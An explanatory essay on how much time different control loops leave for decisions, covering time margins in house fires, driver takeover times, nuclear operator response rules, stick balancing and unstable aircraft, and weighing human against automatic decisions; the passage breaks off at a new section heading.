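# Decision timescales across domains, and which control loops need machine-speed action

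## What it means for a decision to be time-critical

A decision is time-critical when it is worth little after a certain moment and that moment is near. When a short circuit hits a power line, a protective relay (a device that measures the line's current and voltage) has a fraction of a second, too little time for a person, to signal a circuit breaker to open. Otherwise, the fault current may wreck equipment and the trouble may spread. Insurance software can act almost as quickly even when a decision is not time-critical. According to the American insurer Lemonade's annual report (*2025 Form 10-K*), its claims bot has paid claims in as little as two seconds, and software handled roughly 55% of claims at the end of 2025. But a customer whose bicycle was stolen could wait a day for the money, and customers already wait when the bot lacks the authority to settle their claims and passes them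 to human staff.

Both cases are usually called automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standards, defines the term as a device or system independently doing a job that a human formerly did. This definition fits the claims bot better than the relay, because no human ever opened a breaker at a relay's speed.

### Time available, time required and time margin

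A *control loop* is a cycle in which a person or machine measures a system, makes a decision, acts, and measures again to see what happened. A thermostat runs one, and so does a nurse who adjusts a drip and then checks the patient's blood pressure. *Latency* is the delay between an event and the response to it, and every stage of the loop adds to it.

*Time available* runs from the first usable sign of a problem to the last moment at which action still prevents the harm. A sensor can register a problem well before anyone hears of it, and the sign isn't usable until someone does. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of an airliner whose engine catches fire during takeoff. So that it doesn't distract the pilots, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches 400 feet, or until 25 seconds after it passes the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. If the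 crew relies on the bell, their time available starts only when it rings.

*Time required* is how long a person, team or machine needs to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide and act. The *time margin* is the time available minus the time required. If the margin is negative, that decider cannot act in time, however skilled.

Nuclear engineers use the same subtraction when they estimate whether a control-room crew will act in time. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* breaks the timeline into a system time window T_SW, from the reactor's shutdown to the outcome everyone wants to avoid; a delay T_delay before the crew gets its cue; a median response time T_½; and a time t_m to work the controls. In the terms used here:

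time margin = (T_SW − T_delay) − (T_½ + t_m)

The time available is the window minus the delay, and the time required is the response time plus the time at the controls. Because T_½ is a median, with a margin of exactly zero about half of all crews would be too late. The window usually comes from simulation. In one study published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts simulated three kinds of accident in a pressurized-water reactor, including a loss of the normal water supply to the steam generators, to find the latest time at which an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria.

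NIST, the US standards agency, set fires in a manufactured home and a two-story house and measured the time from the smoke alarm until heat, smoke or toxic gas made escape unlikely. For a cooking fire in the manufactured home's kitchen, photoelectric alarms (which detect smoke by its effect on a beam of light) gave people an average of 592 seconds to escape. A young couple standing in the kitchen need about 5 seconds to walk out, which leaves 587. A young family asleep at night need 55 seconds to dress, call the fire department, pick up wallets and keys and wake two children, then 35 to walk to the door. That total of 90 seconds still leaves them more than eight minutes.

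Other fires in the same home leave much less time to act. The times below are in seconds, for photoelectric alarms in the sparsest layout NIST tested.

| Fire | Time available | Margin, young family at night (needs 90) | Margin, elderly couple with children at night (needs 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, cooking | 592 | 502 | 457 |
| Living room, flaming | 89 | −1 | −46 |
| Bedroom, flaming | 58 | −32 | −77 |
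| Bedroom, flaming, door closed | 876 | 786 | 741 |

An ionization alarm, which detects smoke by its effect on a small electric current, reacts sooner to flames. It raises the time available in the living-room fire to 147 seconds and makes both margins positive, though the elderly couple's is only 12 seconds.

These margins are probably too generous. NIST's escape times assume that the family has already heard and understood the alarm, so they leave out the time spent waking up and identifying the noise. That time belongs in what fire engineers call required safe egress time, which they compare with available safe egress time. The 90-second figure also represents many different families with a single number. *Improving Smoke Alarm Performance* (Cleary, 2014) handles this better by treating the delay before people start moving as a distribution and calculating a probability of escape. Measured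 response times vary widely, so any single figure for how fast "a person" responds deserves the same suspicion.

### Approving, vetoing and setting the rules

In the fire example, the machine only gives a warning. Once a machine can also act, the time a person needs during the event depends on the person's role. Inagaki reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for the human.

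*Human approval* means that the machine does not act until a person says yes. The full time the person requires has to fit inside the time available, with enough left for the machine to carry out the order. If the person is slow or out of the room, the harm happens.

*Human veto* means that the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Inagaki's example is a ground-collision system for combat aircraft, which warns the pilot to pull up and takes the controls if the pilot does not respond. A pilot who reacts slowly no longer causes a crash, but may fail to prevent a *false activation*, an automatic action taken when there was no need for it. The veto window therefore has to be long enough for someone to recognize a mistake and stop it, and half a second is too short.

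When rules are set beforehand, somebody decides days or years before the event what will trigger the machine and what it may do, so this takes no time during the event. According to Inagaki, the US Navy's Aegis air-defense system can run under full manual control, with everything automatic except the fire button, or with no operator action when the reaction time is too short for one. Whoever selects the fully automatic mode has made the decision before any missile appears.

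Each step away from human approval does not always make the loop faster. Inagaki reports a simulation he ran with colleagues of a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant, where the operator or the automation must shut off the coolant flow in a particular pipe. They compared approval, veto, and automatic action with notice to the operator. Veto had the shortest expected completion time, and automatic action was best only for the operator's mental workload. The simulation allowed for unreliable automation as well as unreliable people, so veto was probably faster because an operator who can step in sometimes corrects the automation's mistakes.

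Many writers describe these roles as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defense-policy magazine, argues against using these terms for weapons because they falsely imply continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. The criticism seems right well beyond weapons, since "on the loop" doesn't specify how many seconds the person has to respond.

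### Why people automate decisions

There are four main reasons to give a decision to a machine: the deadline is too short for a person, there are too many decisions, people cost more, or people are less reliable at the task. Several reasons can apply to the same loop, but each calls for different evidence and has a different remedy.

Under the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, certain defensive systems supervised by an operator can skip a senior-level review if they intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The previous version of the policy used the same phrase. A time-critical attack leaves defenders too few seconds to decide, whereas a saturation attack sends more weapons at once than they can handle, which is a problem of *decision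 volume*, the number of decisions per unit of time.

More staff can help with a high volume of decisions, but not with a deadline shorter than the time one person needs to decide. Suppose ten missiles appear together, each leaving 60 seconds to respond, and an operator needs 20 seconds for each. One operator can deal with three, and four can deal with all ten. But if each missile leaves only 10 seconds, even a hundred operators would miss them all. High volume is a problem of cost as long as there are trained people left to hire.

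A machine can be the better choice even with hours to spare, because people make slips on dull tasks. Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what machines do better than people, which Inagaki reprints, includes quick response but also repetitive routine work and doing many things at once. Inagaki also describes three traditional ways of dividing work between people and machines: give each task to whichever does it better, automate everything that technology can automate, or choose whatever is cheapest. Only the first can take a deadline into account.

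Organizations often give speed as their public reason for automating decisions. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flags mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the test or treatment billed. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that it had created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings". Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, instead emphasized the savings. He said that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, and that the system had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

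Muney's account fits the facts better. Cigna said that these reviews take place after the patient has received care. According to the Department of Labor, US law allows employer health plans up to 30 days to decide claims of that kind, which is about two million times as long as 1.2 seconds. The company lacked doctors' hours. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each of those 300,000 claims, the work would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

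People can give speed as the official reason for automating a decision without lying. Software really is faster, and it is easy to mistake "this is fast" for "this had to be fast". A deadline is also easier to defend than a cost saving. If no human could have acted in time, nobody has to justify removing the human, but if the reason is to save money, people may ask who gets the money and who bears the mistakes. Some companies are open about both speed and savings. Lemonade advertises near-instant claims and also tells investors that its cost per pet claim fell from $65 to $14.

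### Physical and rule-made deadlines

The 30-day limit is a *rule-made deadline*. It exists because of a rule, policy or design choice, and would change if that choice changed. A *physical deadline* is set by how fast a process moves, such as a voltage falling, a missile approaching or a room filling with smoke. A simple test is whether everyone involved could extend the deadline by agreeing to wait, as the insurer and the patient could but people in a burning building could not.

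Some rules stand in for physical deadlines. Health plans must decide urgent claims within 72 hours at most because the patient may be getting worse. The 30-day limit for claims on care already given is much less urgent and exists mainly out of fairness to people waiting for their money.

Physical deadlines can change too, because they depend partly on human choices such as furniture. In NIST's tests, flaming fires made conditions untenable in 3 minutes on average, compared with 17 minutes in similar tests in 1975 and 1976. Different safety criteria may account for part of the gap, but the fires also grew much faster, which NIST links to the upholstered furniture and mattresses it burned.

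### Three questions for any loop

One test of whether a decision is time-critical is whether the harm becomes irreversible before a competent person could act. This is the time margin again. A competent person is trained, awake and at their post, since a loop that fails only because nobody was on duty has a staffing problem. Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it later at modest cost. A wrongly denied insurance claim is usually reversible in principle, because the patient can appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to do so.

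The time available for a decision can sometimes be lengthened at tolerable cost. In the NIST bedroom fire, a closed door raised it from 58 seconds to 876 at no cost. Earlier detection also lengthens it. In kitchen-fire tests published by the CPSC, the US consumer-product safety agency, the smoke alarms farthest from the fire could leave less than 120 seconds to get out, and the results favored a more central spot closer to the kitchen. Shortening the time required also widens the margin, which is why fire-safety educators want families to practice their escape. For a short circuit on a power line, neither approach comes close to giving a human operator enough time.

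A machine can act early on weak evidence when a false activation would do little harm. A smoke alarm closer to the kitchen gives earlier warning of a fire but also goes off more often during cooking. NIST advises people to keep alarms as far from cooking appliances as they can while still covering the area, and found that ionization alarms could sound in the early stages of cooking, before there was noticeable smoke. These false alarms are annoying, but a relay that trips for no reason cuts off a healthy line, and an air-defense system that fires at the wrong aircraft kills the people in it. When mistakes are this harmful, the machine has to wait for better evidence, which uses up some of the few seconds it has to act.

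## How long people take to react, take over, diagnose and agree

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, but can take half an hour or more to work out what has gone wrong in a nuclear plant. The difference depends mostly on whether the person already knows, when the signal arrives, what it means and what to do about it. Very little of it comes from the speed of their senses or hands.

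### Reacting and choosing

*Simple reaction time* is the delay between a signal and a response when there is only one signal and one thing to do. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, aged 18 to 65. A bull's-eye flashed on a screen every one to two seconds, and each person clicked a mouse as fast as they could, 120 times. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delays of the monitor and mouse.

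Reaction times varied little between people, with a standard deviation of 27 milliseconds, and the oldest group averaged only 21 milliseconds slower than the youngest. Other large studies report averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues suspect that computer delays, which can reach 100 milliseconds, account for some of that spread. They estimate that their participants took 131 milliseconds to detect the bull's-eye and spent the rest of the reaction time moving the finger.

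This is close to a best case, because the participants knew what was coming and had nothing else to do. Even so, they gave no valid response within a second to about 3% of the flashes.

A choice between several responses takes longer. In the early 1950s the British psychologist William Edmund Hick arranged ten lamps in a circle, gave his subject a key for each finger and lit a lamp at random every five seconds. He found that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, a relation now called Hick's law. A common form is:

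T = a + b × log₂ n

Here n is the number of equally likely options, a is the simple reaction time, and b is the time that each doubling of the options adds. (Hick's own version uses n + 1, to count "no signal" as an option.) For undemanding tasks, *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* cites values of b between 30 and 40 milliseconds. If a is 230 milliseconds and b is 35, reacting takes 265 milliseconds with two options, 335 with eight and 440 with sixty-four. If b were four times as large, reacting with eight options would still take only 650 milliseconds.

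Practice can flatten the curve further. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that some researchers found the number of options makes no difference for well-trained people. But Hick's law only describes people who have already learned which key goes with which lamp, so it can't be used to estimate how long someone will puzzle over an alarm they don't understand.

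### Taking back control of a car

When an automated car reaches a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over, usually with a sound, a light or a vibration. The driver has to look up, see what is happening, choose between braking and steering, and get hands and feet back to the controls. *Takeover time* runs from the signal (or from the hazard, if the car gives no signal) until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

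*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the experiments used driving simulators, and five used a real car. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

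Within the same experiments, drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those without one. Drivers were also one second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the 129 experiments tested each driver in several conditions, so the published averages are probably shorter than the time a real driver would need after months without a takeover.

Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more time available, which researchers on automated driving call the *time budget*. In experiments that compared a short budget with a long one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the long one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists a typical case from 2024: drivers took 2.07 seconds with a budget of 3 seconds, 2.98 with 7 and 3.47 with 11, then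 slightly less, 3.08, with 15.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction, taken from earlier research on braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and shifts in the seat before touching the wheel. The same distinction may explain why the researchers found no consistent effect of age, even though older people have slower simple reactions.

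This complicates calculating the time margin by subtraction, because the time required depends partly on the time available. If an experiment gives drivers plenty of time, their average takeover time overstates the minimum they need. An average from an experiment with little time may describe a worse takeover, since hurried drivers sometimes brake or swerve violently. Anyone who quotes a time required should therefore specify how good the response has to be.

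Takeover times can be shorter on real roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained testers watching for trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

A driver who has just touched the brake still needs time to slow down or change lanes. Liang and colleagues call this time the takeover buffer. They took ten experiments that had suggested a sufficient time budget, subtracted the takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds, from those budgets, and got an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. In eight of the ten experiments, the suggested budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the average partly reflects which budgets the experimenters tried.

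Liang and colleagues also hypothesize that takeovers get better as the time budget grows and then slowly get worse, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They want others to test this in simulators. One experiment in their review suggests otherwise, at least for comfort, because older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Takeover times are right-skewed. Nerves limit how fast anyone can respond, but some people take two or three times the average. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers on the phone in heavy traffic had 7 seconds to respond. They took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds, so the average driver had more than 3 seconds to spare.

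If their times follow a log-normal distribution, a standard right-skewed curve, about one driver in 60 would still not have touched the controls when the 7 seconds ran out. With a symmetrical bell curve of the same mean and standard deviation, it would be about one in 280, so the skewed curve implies more than four times as many crashes.

Zhang and colleagues also say of their 2.72-second average that the risk of a collision depends on the outliers. Conditions with a higher average had a wider spread too (the correlation was 0.82), so the average is some guide to slow drivers. But it leaves out people who never responded, and it can't show the one driver in 100,000 who is asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe time budget.

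### Watching for something that rarely happens

People in takeover experiments generally expect something to happen, whereas someone who supervises an automatic system may wait hours for a signal, and people get worse at noticing signals as they wait. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the laboratory evidence to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose observers missed more targets after the first half hour on watch. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

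In a later experiment, people watched a clock-like dial for an occasional double step while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they missed more double steps and also reacted more slowly to the flashes. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both problems.

The decline doesn't appear in every task. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, participants had to hold back a response whenever a particular stimulus appeared. Their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks of a demanding version, but stayed near 65% in an easier one.

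Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, grow more reluctant to report one when unsure, or stop looking. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to new experiments in which motivation and interest reduced the decline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention simply runs out.

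Whatever the cause, a veto window that gives a fresh human supervisor enough time may be too short for the same supervisor two hours later.

### Diagnosing a fault: the 30-minute rule

After noticing an alarm, operators in a nuclear control room still have to find out what has broken, often while many other alarms are sounding. Nuclear regulators compare the time operators need with the time they have, and their design rule is that a plant should stay safe for roughly the first 30 minutes after a serious fault even if nobody does anything.

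*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains the two principles behind the British version. ESS.8 covers faults that develop fast, typically in less than 30 minutes. Safety systems should respond to these automatically and do their whole job without human help. ESS.9 covers faults that eventually require people to step in. The company running the plant must show that its safety systems can work unaided for long enough before then, and the expected minimum is about 30 minutes.

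The crew may act sooner, either by starting a safety system before it starts automatically or by trying to restore one that has failed. But the design should stop them from switching off a system that is responding correctly, because a confused crew could do that by mistake.

ONR's method for checking a human action works like a timetable. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Step | Minutes after the fault |
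|---|---|
| The plant needs a safety system | 0 |
| An alarm tells the crew | 2 |
| The crew has diagnosed the fault and is ready to act (estimate) | 14 |
| Earliest moment at which the safety case may count on the crew acting | 32 |
| The crew finishes a six-minute task that starts the system | 38 |

The plant passes if the safety system can start as late as minute 38 and still bring the plant to a safe condition. The crew would probably finish at minute 20, and the 18-minute difference is a margin in case that estimate is wrong. If the crew needed 40 minutes to diagnose the fault, the analyst would have to use 40 minutes instead of 30.

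The British 30 minutes start when an alarm or display tells the operators that a safety system is needed. Under the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) rule, which covers only reactors, the 30 minutes start at the event that causes the trouble. For many faults the two moments nearly coincide. But if the instruments did not detect a leak for 20 minutes, a crew under the WENRA rule could have only 10 minutes left, while a British crew would still have all 30. The British version fits the definition of time available better.

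The 30-minute figure is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and don't yet understand the situation. A fixed period also forces designers to install large enough safety systems, such as a tank with enough cooling water to last until operators have had time to think. ONR states that the figure does not rest on a systematic analysis of how long operators need, a time that would differ for every fault and plant.

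American engineers have used finer figures. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), or ANSI/ANS-58.8, gave designers a test for whether they could leave an action to operators or had to automate it. As engineers applied it in 2014, the standard allowed 5 minutes to diagnose a fairly common incident, 10 for an infrequent one and 20 for the most serious faults. It allowed another 1, 3 or 5 minutes, respectively, for the action, plus one minute for each separate manipulation. After one of the most serious faults, a crew with four controls to operate would get 20 minutes to diagnose and 9 to act.

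The 1984 criteria deliberately included conservative margins, according to the General Electric conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, and a working group later compared the criteria with newer industry data. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), also covers how to validate and track response times.

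Diagnosis takes up most of the time in all of these figures. If operators took a full second to react to an alarm instead of a quarter of a second, a 20-minute diagnosis would grow by only 0.75 seconds. A crew that is ten minutes short therefore can't make up the time with a louder alarm or faster reactions. Clearer displays might save enough time, and so might procedures that tell the crew how to respond to the plant's readings without first working out what broke.

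The same logic explains the exceptions to the rule. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who may get credit for responding in far less than 30 minutes because the driver is already at the controls, only a few things can go wrong, all of them are obvious, and the right response is always to stop. Pilots who have trained to follow a collision alert are in a similar position. At some chemical plants on nuclear sites, the response may be to evacuate, which can also take less than 30 minutes.

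Older plants that depend on earlier human action can keep doing so if the company shows why automation is not reasonably practicable and proves that the crew has enough time. WENRA likewise accepts earlier actions if the company justifies them and crews regularly practice the written procedures in a full-scale simulator. The rule also doesn't apply to estimates of overall accident probability, which use realistic times, or to severe accidents beyond what the plant was designed to withstand. ONR still advises considerable caution about relying on quick human action in a severe accident, because crews have experienced one only in exercises.

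### What regulators assumed about mistakes

More time is valuable only if it reduces errors. In 1982, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were considering whether to make plants automate more of the safety actions that operators performed. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, they assumed that trained operators would fail about 1 time in 100 in the stressful early period and about 1 time in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail 1 time in 10,000.

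These rates were assumptions in a cost-benefit calculation, which also assumed that operator error made up 40% of total plant risk. The staff called the uncertainties very large, and thought that a more detailed analysis of particular designs could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The rates also count only failures when the plant needs a safety system, so they leave out false activations, one of the main drawbacks of automation.

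The staff estimated the cost at $72 million for 143 plants and gave the issue medium priority. The NRC eventually closed it without any new requirements. By then plants had made operators more reliable without automating their actions, through better training, simulators that matched their own control rooms, and emergency procedures based on symptoms.

### Agreeing

Involving more people adds time. If a control room sends someone to close a valve by hand, ONR expects the analyst to allow 30 minutes for diagnosis, then add the time to pass on the message, travel to the valve and close it. If those steps take 3, 12 and 5 minutes, the valve closes at minute 50. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 30 minutes as an example of a minimum for control-room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, though ONR warns that 60 may not be enough.

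Group decisions have no typical duration comparable to the 2.72 seconds for a takeover, because the time depends heavily on who has to be found and how much they have to be told. Each additional person whose consent is required makes a long delay more likely. Suppose three officials must all approve an action, and each independently has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes. The chance that all three answer in time is 0.9³, or 73%. With five officials, it is 59%. If any one of the three can approve the action alone, the chance of getting an answer in time is 99.9%.

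Those figures cover only the time to get an answer. Officials who have not been following the event must also understand it before their approval is worth anything. People with heavy caseloads sometimes skip that step and approve within seconds.

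## How delay limits control, and when a machine should have the decision

The effect of a ten-second wait for approval depends on how much worse the problem gets in that time. A slowly overheating tank hardly changes in ten seconds, while a broomstick balanced on a palm falls to the floor. Control engineers compare such cases by how fast an error grows. The faster it grows, the less delay a controller can tolerate, whether the controller is a person or a computer.

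### How long an unstable process leaves

A process is *unstable* if a small error in it grows by itself. When a balanced stick tilts slightly, gravity pulls it further over, and the pull gets stronger as the tilt increases. While the tilt is still small, it grows exponentially:

x(t) = x₀ × e^(pt)

Here x₀ is the error at the start, t is the time in seconds and p is the growth rate per second. The error doubles every 0.69/p seconds.

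Let x_d be the smallest error that a person or sensor can detect, and x_max the largest from which the process can still recover. The time available is the time the error takes to grow from one to the other. Setting x_max = x_d × e^(pt) and solving for t gives:

time available = (1/p) × ln(x_max / x_d)

Suppose someone notices a tilt of half a degree and can still save the stick at 20 degrees. The ratio is 40, and its natural logarithm is 3.7. Dividing that by the growth rate p gives the time available, which is 1.2 seconds if p is 3.1 per second and just over six minutes if p is 0.01 per second. Because the time grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, a sensor ten times as sensitive adds only 0.74 seconds at the faster growth rate. Halving the growth rate doubles the time available.

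x_max is easy to overestimate, because a process can become impossible to recover well before anything breaks. In *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture later printed, the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) points out that every real control has a maximum force and speed, so past a certain error even the strongest correction is too weak or too slow. A prototype of Saab's Gripen fighter, an unstable design, crashed on landing in 1989. Stein cites press reports, from before the official findings, that the control hardware had worked but the control software became unstable when the control surfaces reached their top speed.

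### What delay does to a control loop

The time available covers a single correction. Balancing a stick takes a constant stream of them, each based on slightly old information. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, give a proof of how much harm the delay must do. Let τ be the latency from measurement to correction. Every measurement contains some noise, and the controller turns part of that noise into real movement of the stick. At the worst frequency, the movement is larger than the noise by a factor of at least:

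e^(pτ)

This holds for every controller, human or machine. To see roughly why, suppose the tip of the stick appears to be one millimeter too far left. If it really is, the error will have grown to e^(pτ) millimeters by the time your hand moves, so the correction has to be that large. If you misjudged the position and the stick was well balanced, the same correction pushes it off by about that much. Ignoring small readings doesn't solve the problem, because the true errors among them would keep growing. Better prediction doesn't help either, because any prediction starts from the faulty measurement and multiplies its error by the same factor.

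The proof starts with T(s), the factor by which the loop turns noise into movement for signals that vary as e^(st). Any controller that keeps the stick up must have T(p) = 1. The delay contributes a factor of e^(−pτ) to T(p), so the rest of the loop must contribute e^(pτ). A standard theorem about such functions then implies that the amplification is at least e^(pτ) at some real frequency.

For a stick much lighter than the arm, p is close to √(g/l), where g is the acceleration of gravity and l is the stick's effective length, two-thirds of its real length. Short sticks therefore fall faster than long ones. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for someone balancing by eye. The table compares that delay with a ten-second wait for approval.

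| Process | Growth rate p (per second) | Doubling time | Minimum amplification, 0.3 s delay | Minimum amplification, 10 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick, effective length 1 m | 3.13 | 0.22 s | 2.6 | 40 trillion |
| Stick, effective length 0.25 m | 6.26 | 0.11 s | 6.5 | more than 10²⁷ |
| Slow process | 0.01 | 69 s | 1.003 | 1.1 |

With the longer stick and a ten-second delay, a misreading of a hundredth of a millimeter would grow, according to the formula, to an error of 400,000 kilometers. In practice, the stick would fall within the first second or two. In the slow process, an error grows by only about 10% in ten seconds, so a person could approve every correction. The effect of a delay depends on the product of p and τ, which determines how many times the error doubles during the delay.

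Where the sensor points can matter even more than the delay. Leong and Doyle's formula has an extra term for people who look at a low point on the stick and can't see the rest. Looking halfway up the one-meter effective length raises the minimum amplification from 2.6 to about 15, while lengthening the delay from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds would raise it only to 4.8.

Leong and Doyle also suggest a demonstration of delay that needs no stick. If you hold your head still and shake your hand in front of your eyes, the hand looks blurry. If you hold your hand still and shake your head just as fast, the hand looks sharper. The same muscles move your eyes both times, but when you shake your head, they are controlled by a fast reflex that senses head movement, whereas tracking a moving hand depends on slower visual processing.

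Zgonnikov, Lubashevsky and colleagues (2014), in *To react or not to react?*, had ten people use a computer mouse to balance two virtual sticks, one slow and one fast. The fast stick's tilt grew about 2.3 times as quickly, and the mouse also moved it more strongly. Nobody dropped the slow stick. One person never dropped the fast stick either, and the others averaged between 0.9 and 6.4 falls a minute with it. The five best balancers often left small, visible tilts alone, while the other five seemed to react to every tilt they noticed. This is consistent with the problem of noise, since someone who corrects a tiny tilt may be correcting a misreading.

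If the limit is too high for a task, Leong and Doyle advise redesigning the system. A longer stick, a shorter delay or a more accurate sensor would help, but a different controller with the same delay can't get below the limit.

### An airplane too unstable to fly by hand

The X-29 was an American research airplane with wings that swept forward. Two of them made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. The designers made it unstable on purpose, because a stable airplane needs a tail that pushes down, which wastes lift and adds weight. The X-29's lift acted ahead of its center of gravity, so when the nose rose, the added lift pushed it up further. The designers wanted only slight instability at supersonic speeds, but lift acts further forward at lower speeds, which made the airplane much harder to control there.

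Stein says the aircraft's pitch errors grew at a rate of up to 6 per second. At the top rate, an error doubled every 0.12 seconds. He compares flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, which no one could expect a pilot to keep up for long. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum amplification is about 6.

Even computers found the X-29 difficult. Stein measures a controller's speed by its *available bandwidth*, the highest frequency at which the whole loop still behaves as designed. He puts this at 10 to 15 radians per second for a person and 40 for the X-29. As a rule of thumb, the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, which for the X-29 would have been 60. Stein derives a formula for the smallest possible peak in how much the loop amplifies disturbances:

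minimum peak = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ω_a)

Here Ω_a is the available bandwidth and Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the designers want good performance, which is 3 radians per second for the X-29. The result is about 1.7 for the X-29's computers and would be 5.7 for a pilot with a bandwidth of 12.5 radians per second trying to perform equally well.

A peak of 1.7 was already too high to guarantee the military's usual safety margins. Several teams tried to design a controller that met those margins, and argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. Stein says this calculation would have settled the argument at the start. The X-29 flew only because it received an exemption.

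In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) of NASA rechecked Stein's analysis with more detailed models. The growth rate varied from 1.5 to 5.2 per second with flight conditions. Stein's bandwidth figure of 40 was about right, but he had attributed it to fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate. Grauer attributed it mainly to the actuators that move the control surfaces, and to the control software, which had raised the bandwidth from about 25. So engineers can gain some bandwidth through design, but they can't get around a fixed delay.

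Grauer also studied the X-59, a NASA airplane designed for a quieter sonic boom. Its worst growth rate is about 3.1 per second, the same as for the one-meter stick and about half Stein's figure for the X-29. Yet the X-59 isn't much easier to control than the X-29, because its body starts to flex at about half the frequency. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insights but is too imprecise for designing a controller.

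When a computer does something no pilot can do, the pilot can't take over if the computer fails. Stein says that if such a controller fails, "you eject or you die." He estimates that even the best electronic equipment fails about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so the X-29 had three digital control channels. If one failed, the other two could outvote it. But all three could contain the same design error, so the X-29 also had three simpler analog channels as a backup.

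### Choosing who makes a single decision

Many urgent situations call for one decision, such as whether to shut down a machine after an alarm. Speed is then only part of the comparison, because a fast decision can be wrong. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose choosing whichever decider has the better expected result. The calculation needs the probability that a failure is real, how often the human and the machine each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If costs are counted relative to a correct decision, it can take this form:

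expected loss = r × m × C_m + (1 − r) × f × C_f

Here r is the probability of a real failure. The decider misses a real failure with probability m, at a cost of C_m, and acts on a false alarm with probability f, at a cost of C_f.

As an invented example, suppose a miss causes a loss of 1,000 and a false activation causes a loss of 10. The human misses 10% of real failures and acts needlessly in 1% of the other cases, while the machine misses 2% and acts needlessly in 5%.

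| Situation | Human's expected loss | Machine's expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 is a real failure | 1.10 | 0.70 | Machine |
| 1 case in 1,000 is a real failure | 0.20 | 0.52 | Human |
| 1 in 1,000, and the human is too late half the time | 0.65 | 0.52 | Machine |

Real failures are rarer in the second row than in the first, while the human and the machine are each as good at the job as before. False activations therefore make up more of the total loss, so a machine that is worth having where failures are common can do more harm than good where they are rare.

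The third row adds a deadline. The human still judges 90% of real failures correctly, but half of those judgments come too late, so the effective miss rate rises from 10% to 55%. Under this method, even a human who is always late can be the better choice if false activations are harmful enough, because doing nothing may be better than acting wrongly. A negative time margin therefore means that the human can't be relied on to act in time, but it doesn't prove that the machine should act.

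### An engine failure just before takeoff speed

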